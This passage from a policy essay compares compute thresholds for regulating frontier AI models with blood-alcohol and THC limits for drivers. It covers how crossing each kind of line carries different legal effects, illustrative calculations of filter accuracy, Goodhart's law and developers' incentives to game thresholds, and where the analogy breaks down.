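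The state also distinguishes between screening drivers and convicting them. An officer who reasonably suspects drunk driving may ask for a preliminary breath sample and use the result to decide whether to arrest the driver or require a full test. The jury never hears the result or learns that a driver refused the preliminary test. The legislature evidently thought the preliminary test was accurate enough to justify a full test, but not to help convict a driver.

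EU law presumes that a model above the compute threshold poses systemic risk unless the developer proves otherwise, whereas in Colorado the prosecutor still has to prove the case. The difference is reasonable, because the developer has most of the evidence and does not face prison. But the absence of a dangerous ability is hard to prove, so the right to contest the presumption may be less useful than it sounds. Heim and Koessler support this right because compute is a crude measure. They also want test results to determine which safeguards a developer needs, so that it can drop any that turn out to be unnecessary.

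The 2023 US executive order had the mildest legal effect, since crossing its threshold created only a duty to report. But Heim and Koessler point out that a company with no safety tests to report would look irresponsible, so the order also put pressure on companies to run tests.

| Rule | Effect of crossing the line | Does evidence of harmlessness help? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 5 ng/mL of THC | The driver is guilty | No |
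| Colorado, 5 ng/mL of THC | The jury may infer drug influence | Yes, the jury may acquit |
| Colorado, preliminary breath test | The officer may arrest the driver or require a full test | Yes, the full test can clear him |
| EU, 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk | Yes, if the European Commission accepts it |
| US executive order, 10²⁶ FLOP (revoked) | The company must report | No, but the duty was only to report |

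Some critics of compute thresholds object mainly to the legal consequence of crossing one. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepts the thresholds as a temporary way to get leading developers to talk to the government, but not as a basis for rules that impose real costs on developers.

By contrast, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute thresholds at which developers would have to pause. Its main objection to using capability tests as the trigger is that they can't detect kinds of failure nobody has thought of. The tests would instead help regulators adjust the threshold over time.

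This conflicts with Heim and Koessler's principle that cruder proxies should carry less costly and less definitive duties. If a needless pause costs $100 billion and a catastrophe costs $100 trillion, the cutoff formula would still justify a pause when the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 0.1%. Models above a very crude threshold might meet that test, but models below it might too, in which case the formula would justify a pause without any proxy. With stakes this high, whether to pause depends almost entirely on small probabilities that nobody can measure, and people who disagree about them will disagree about pausing however well the threshold works.

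### Compute as a first filter

Most supporters of compute thresholds want to use them to start an inquiry, not to decide its outcome. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, compute identifies the models that deserve attention, and evaluations of those models then determine the safeguards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that compute thresholds "should not be used alone" and suggests that they may work best as an initial screen that takes little effort. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly treats them as a trigger for further scrutiny. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that compute alone should never determine whether a developer may release a model.

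Regulators in other fields work this way too. Heim and Koessler give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a more thorough assessment only if it does. In the EU, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users has to assess the systemic risks it creates.

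The benefit of a second stage can be calculated using the same 1,000 invented models, assuming that the evaluation, like the compute threshold, has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the threshold's.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Above the compute threshold | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Also flagged by the evaluation | about 8 | about 10 | 45% |

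The regulator needs 108 evaluations instead of 1,000. Almost half of the models that both stages flag are dangerous, which is enough to justify expensive safeguards but not a criminal penalty. However, this process misses two of the ten dangerous models. The evaluation wrongly clears one, and the other is never evaluated because it is below the threshold.

The main objection to filtering is that it can miss models that should be examined. Ansari points out that existing thresholds count only training compute, so regulators may never look at a model that becomes highly capable through the way people use it. Brundage and colleagues raise a similar concern about systems trained on specialised data. A better evaluation wouldn't solve either problem, because the filter would exclude these models before they were evaluated.

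Whether a regulator can leave the models below the line untested depends on what share of them are dangerous. In the example with 1,000 models, one of the 892 below the line is dangerous, or about 0.1%. With a cutoff of 1%, leaving them untested is the right decision. In the original example with 100 models, one of the 82 below the line was dangerous, or about 1.2%. With the same cutoff, the regulator would have to test every model, which would make the filter useless.

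A regulator that examines only models above the threshold will not find out which of these situations it is in. The police records on drug recognition examiners had the same gap, because few of the drivers the examiners cleared were given a laboratory test. Random checks below the threshold would help fill the gap, but they are inefficient when dangerous models are rare. Testing 50 of the 892 models at random would have about a 6% chance of including the dangerous one. Checks aimed at models with surprising benchmark scores or very many users should do better. The EU allows for this with a scientific panel, which can alert the European Commission to models below the threshold that may pose systemic risk.

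A filter also needs a figure that someone other than the developer can trust. A driver's blood goes to a laboratory that he does not control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on developers to report their own compute, and that none has an independent technical way to check it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns, citing an earlier AI law in New York, that if companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, most may conclude that it doesn't.

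Other laws can cover some of the cases the filter misses. Heim and Koessler argue that ordinary liability for causing harm and rules on privacy, copyright and discrimination should not depend on compute. A driver at 0.06 who causes a crash can still be prosecuted for how he drove. Similarly, a company whose small model causes damage should still be open to liability, although this does little good if the damage is catastrophic.

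### Goodhart's law

The calculations so far treat a proxy's accuracy as fixed, but a law can change it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that patterns in data usually break down when policymakers start using them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Cases with an extreme value on the proxy usually have extreme noise too, so they are less extreme on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will be better than average, but not the best players available. If compute and risk had a correlation of 0.5, a model two standard deviations above average in compute would typically be one above average in risk. A regulator can correct for this by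 expecting a model with extreme compute to be less extreme in risk.

The extremal form is harder to foresee, because the relationship between the proxy and the outcome changes outside the range in which people measured it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings no longer match the damage. Researchers have measured crash risk over most of the range of alcohol levels that drivers reach, but the largest AI training runs are, by definition, at or beyond the edge of what anyone has measured.

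In the causal form, someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a teacher can raise a student's grade without teaching the student anything. The pretraining loss limit discussed earlier has this weakness, since a company could worsen its measured loss without making the model less capable. Alcohol limits mostly avoid it because alcohol in the blood causes the impairment.

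The adversarial form involves people whose aims differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect the reward, and the number of snakes rose. The response doesn't have to be dishonest. A developer that trains its models efficiently to save money weakens a compute threshold just as much as one that is trying to stay under it.

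Different incentives to game the limit probably explain most of the difference between alcohol and compute as proxies. A driver wants the drink or the company, and impairment is an unwanted side effect. If he drinks less to stay under the limit, he becomes safer. An AI developer sells capability, which is also the source of much of the danger, so it may respond to a compute threshold by using less compute while trying to give up as little capability as possible.

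Suppose that compute predicts a model's capability score with random errors that are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. If a developer builds one design below the compute threshold, its score will on average match the prediction. If the developer tries 100 designs and keeps the best, that model will on average score about 25 points higher than its compute predicts. So even if the threshold is accurate for a typical design, competing developers will tend to keep the designs whose capability it underestimates most.

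The outcome would be worse if very large errors were more common than a normal distribution implies. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that Goodhart's law has only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed, but that if extreme errors are common enough, the goal can get worse as the proxy rises among cases with the highest proxy values. The paper analyses people who push a proxy up, while a developer under a legal threshold has reason to keep it down, but the distribution of errors matters in both situations. An occasional breakthrough that greatly improves capability at the same compute would be an extreme error in using compute as a proxy for capability.

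A proxy's accuracy depends partly on the consequence attached to it. Manheim and Garrabrant note that a proxy becomes less accurate as people put more effort into optimising it. Few developers will redesign a training run to stay under a compute threshold if crossing it means filling in a form, but many will try if it means a pause that costs billions. A threshold that catches 90% of dangerous models under a reporting duty might catch far fewer under a ban, so a regulator can't justify the ban solely by the accuracy it measured under the reporting duty.

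### Where the comparison breaks down

There are far fewer leading AI models than drivers. The Norwegian researchers had records on more than 15,000 drivers, whereas Kumar and Manning expected about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. If three of those 15 models turned out to be dangerous and a threshold had caught all three, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 37%, because a threshold that catches 37% of dangerous models would catch three out of three about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Decades of data from one country might not be enough to measure the accuracy of an AI threshold as precisely as researchers have measured that of alcohol limits.

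AI also has no equivalent of crash statistics, though incident reports could become one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily, starting with a narrow list of harms so that trivial reports don't obscure serious ones. It cites US aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator. But incident reports lack a control group. Borkenstein's team could stop sober drivers at the scenes of earlier accidents, and a similar study of AI would need data on how often comparable models caused no harm.

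Legislators can set drunk-driving limits by average harm, because the deaths caused by dangerous drivers the limit misses are spread over many separate crashes, and the state can improve the rule the next year. A single dangerous AI model might cause more harm than all of those drivers together. The cutoff formula treats one disaster that kills 10,000 people and 10,000 fatal crashes as equally bad, but a society may find it much harder to recover from the disaster, or to learn from it in time. This is a reason to set a lower cutoff for AI than the formula gives, and to depend less on any one filter.

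AI changes faster than researchers can study it. The crash study in Virginia Beach took 20 months to collect its data. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, it falls about twentyfold in 20 months, so a similar study of compute would describe a relationship between compute and ability that no longer held. It is also less obvious which way a compute threshold should move next than it is for alcohol, where American limits have fallen from 0.15 to 0.10 to 0.08. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler add that regulators might raise it if large models prove less dangerous than expected, or if society gets better at withstanding attacks.

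The comparison is weakest on the rights of the accused. A person charged with driving under the influence may get a criminal record, and in Colorado refusing a required blood or breath test can count as evidence against the driver. The Washington court never ruled on the objection that drivers can't know their THC level in advance, because Fraser had dropped it by the time he appealed. A developer knows roughly where its model stands relative to the threshold, has lawyers to advise it, and in most cases faces only extra work if the threshold misclassifies the model. The 91% cutoff for convictions therefore has little bearing on a duty to test or report. It would become relevant if a legislature made it a crime to endanger the public with a model and accepted the compute figure as proof of the danger, because an executive charged under that law would have at least as good an objection as Fraser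 had.
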